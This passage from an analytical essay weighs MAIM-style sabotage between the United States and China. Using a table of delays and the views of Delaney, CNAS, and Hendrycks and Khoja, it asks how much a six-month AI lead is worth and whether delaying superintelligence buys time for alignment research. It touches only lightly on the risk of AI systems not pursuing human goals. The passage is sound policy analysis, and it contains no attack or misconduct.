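| 3 months | None | Leader, by 3 months |
| 6 months | None | Neither |
| 12 months | None | Attacker, by 6 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | Leader, by 6 months |

By this calculation, a delay that would barely matter in a nuclear program could change which country leads in AI. But the calculation assumes that each country's progress is independent of the other's, which is doubtful because the country that falls behind can copy published methods or steal model weights. Delaney thinks China might see no need to attack because it could rely on catching up quickly. The United States could also rely on catching up quickly if it were attacked.

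The value of a six-month lead also depends on what a country can do with it. CNAS argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth or military power, and that this could sometimes be unworkable. Delaney doubts that even early superintelligence could disable all of a rival's nuclear weapons. If they are right, losing a year would hurt a country's companies and its pride, but the country could recover.

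Hendrycks and Khoja answer that time becomes more valuable once AI systems do the research themselves. A state that reached that point a few months before its rivals might come out far ahead, and then a year's delay at the right moment would matter more than any delay to a nuclear program has. But the attacker would have to recognize the moment, and by then the target would also have more chips and more efficient software than at any earlier point.

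In the last row of the table, both countries lose a year, so neither would gain on the other, but superintelligence would arrive a year later. Delaney counts this delay as a possible benefit of MAIM because researchers would have longer to learn how to make such systems pursue the goals people give them. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise hope to hold off the most dangerous projects for some years while governments work out how to verify restraint. Defenders of the Osirak raid similarly argue that it delayed Iraq's program until the Gulf War and the inspections that followed. In the eight months after June 2025, Iran agreed to inspections, but the agreement lasted ten weeks and a second war followed.
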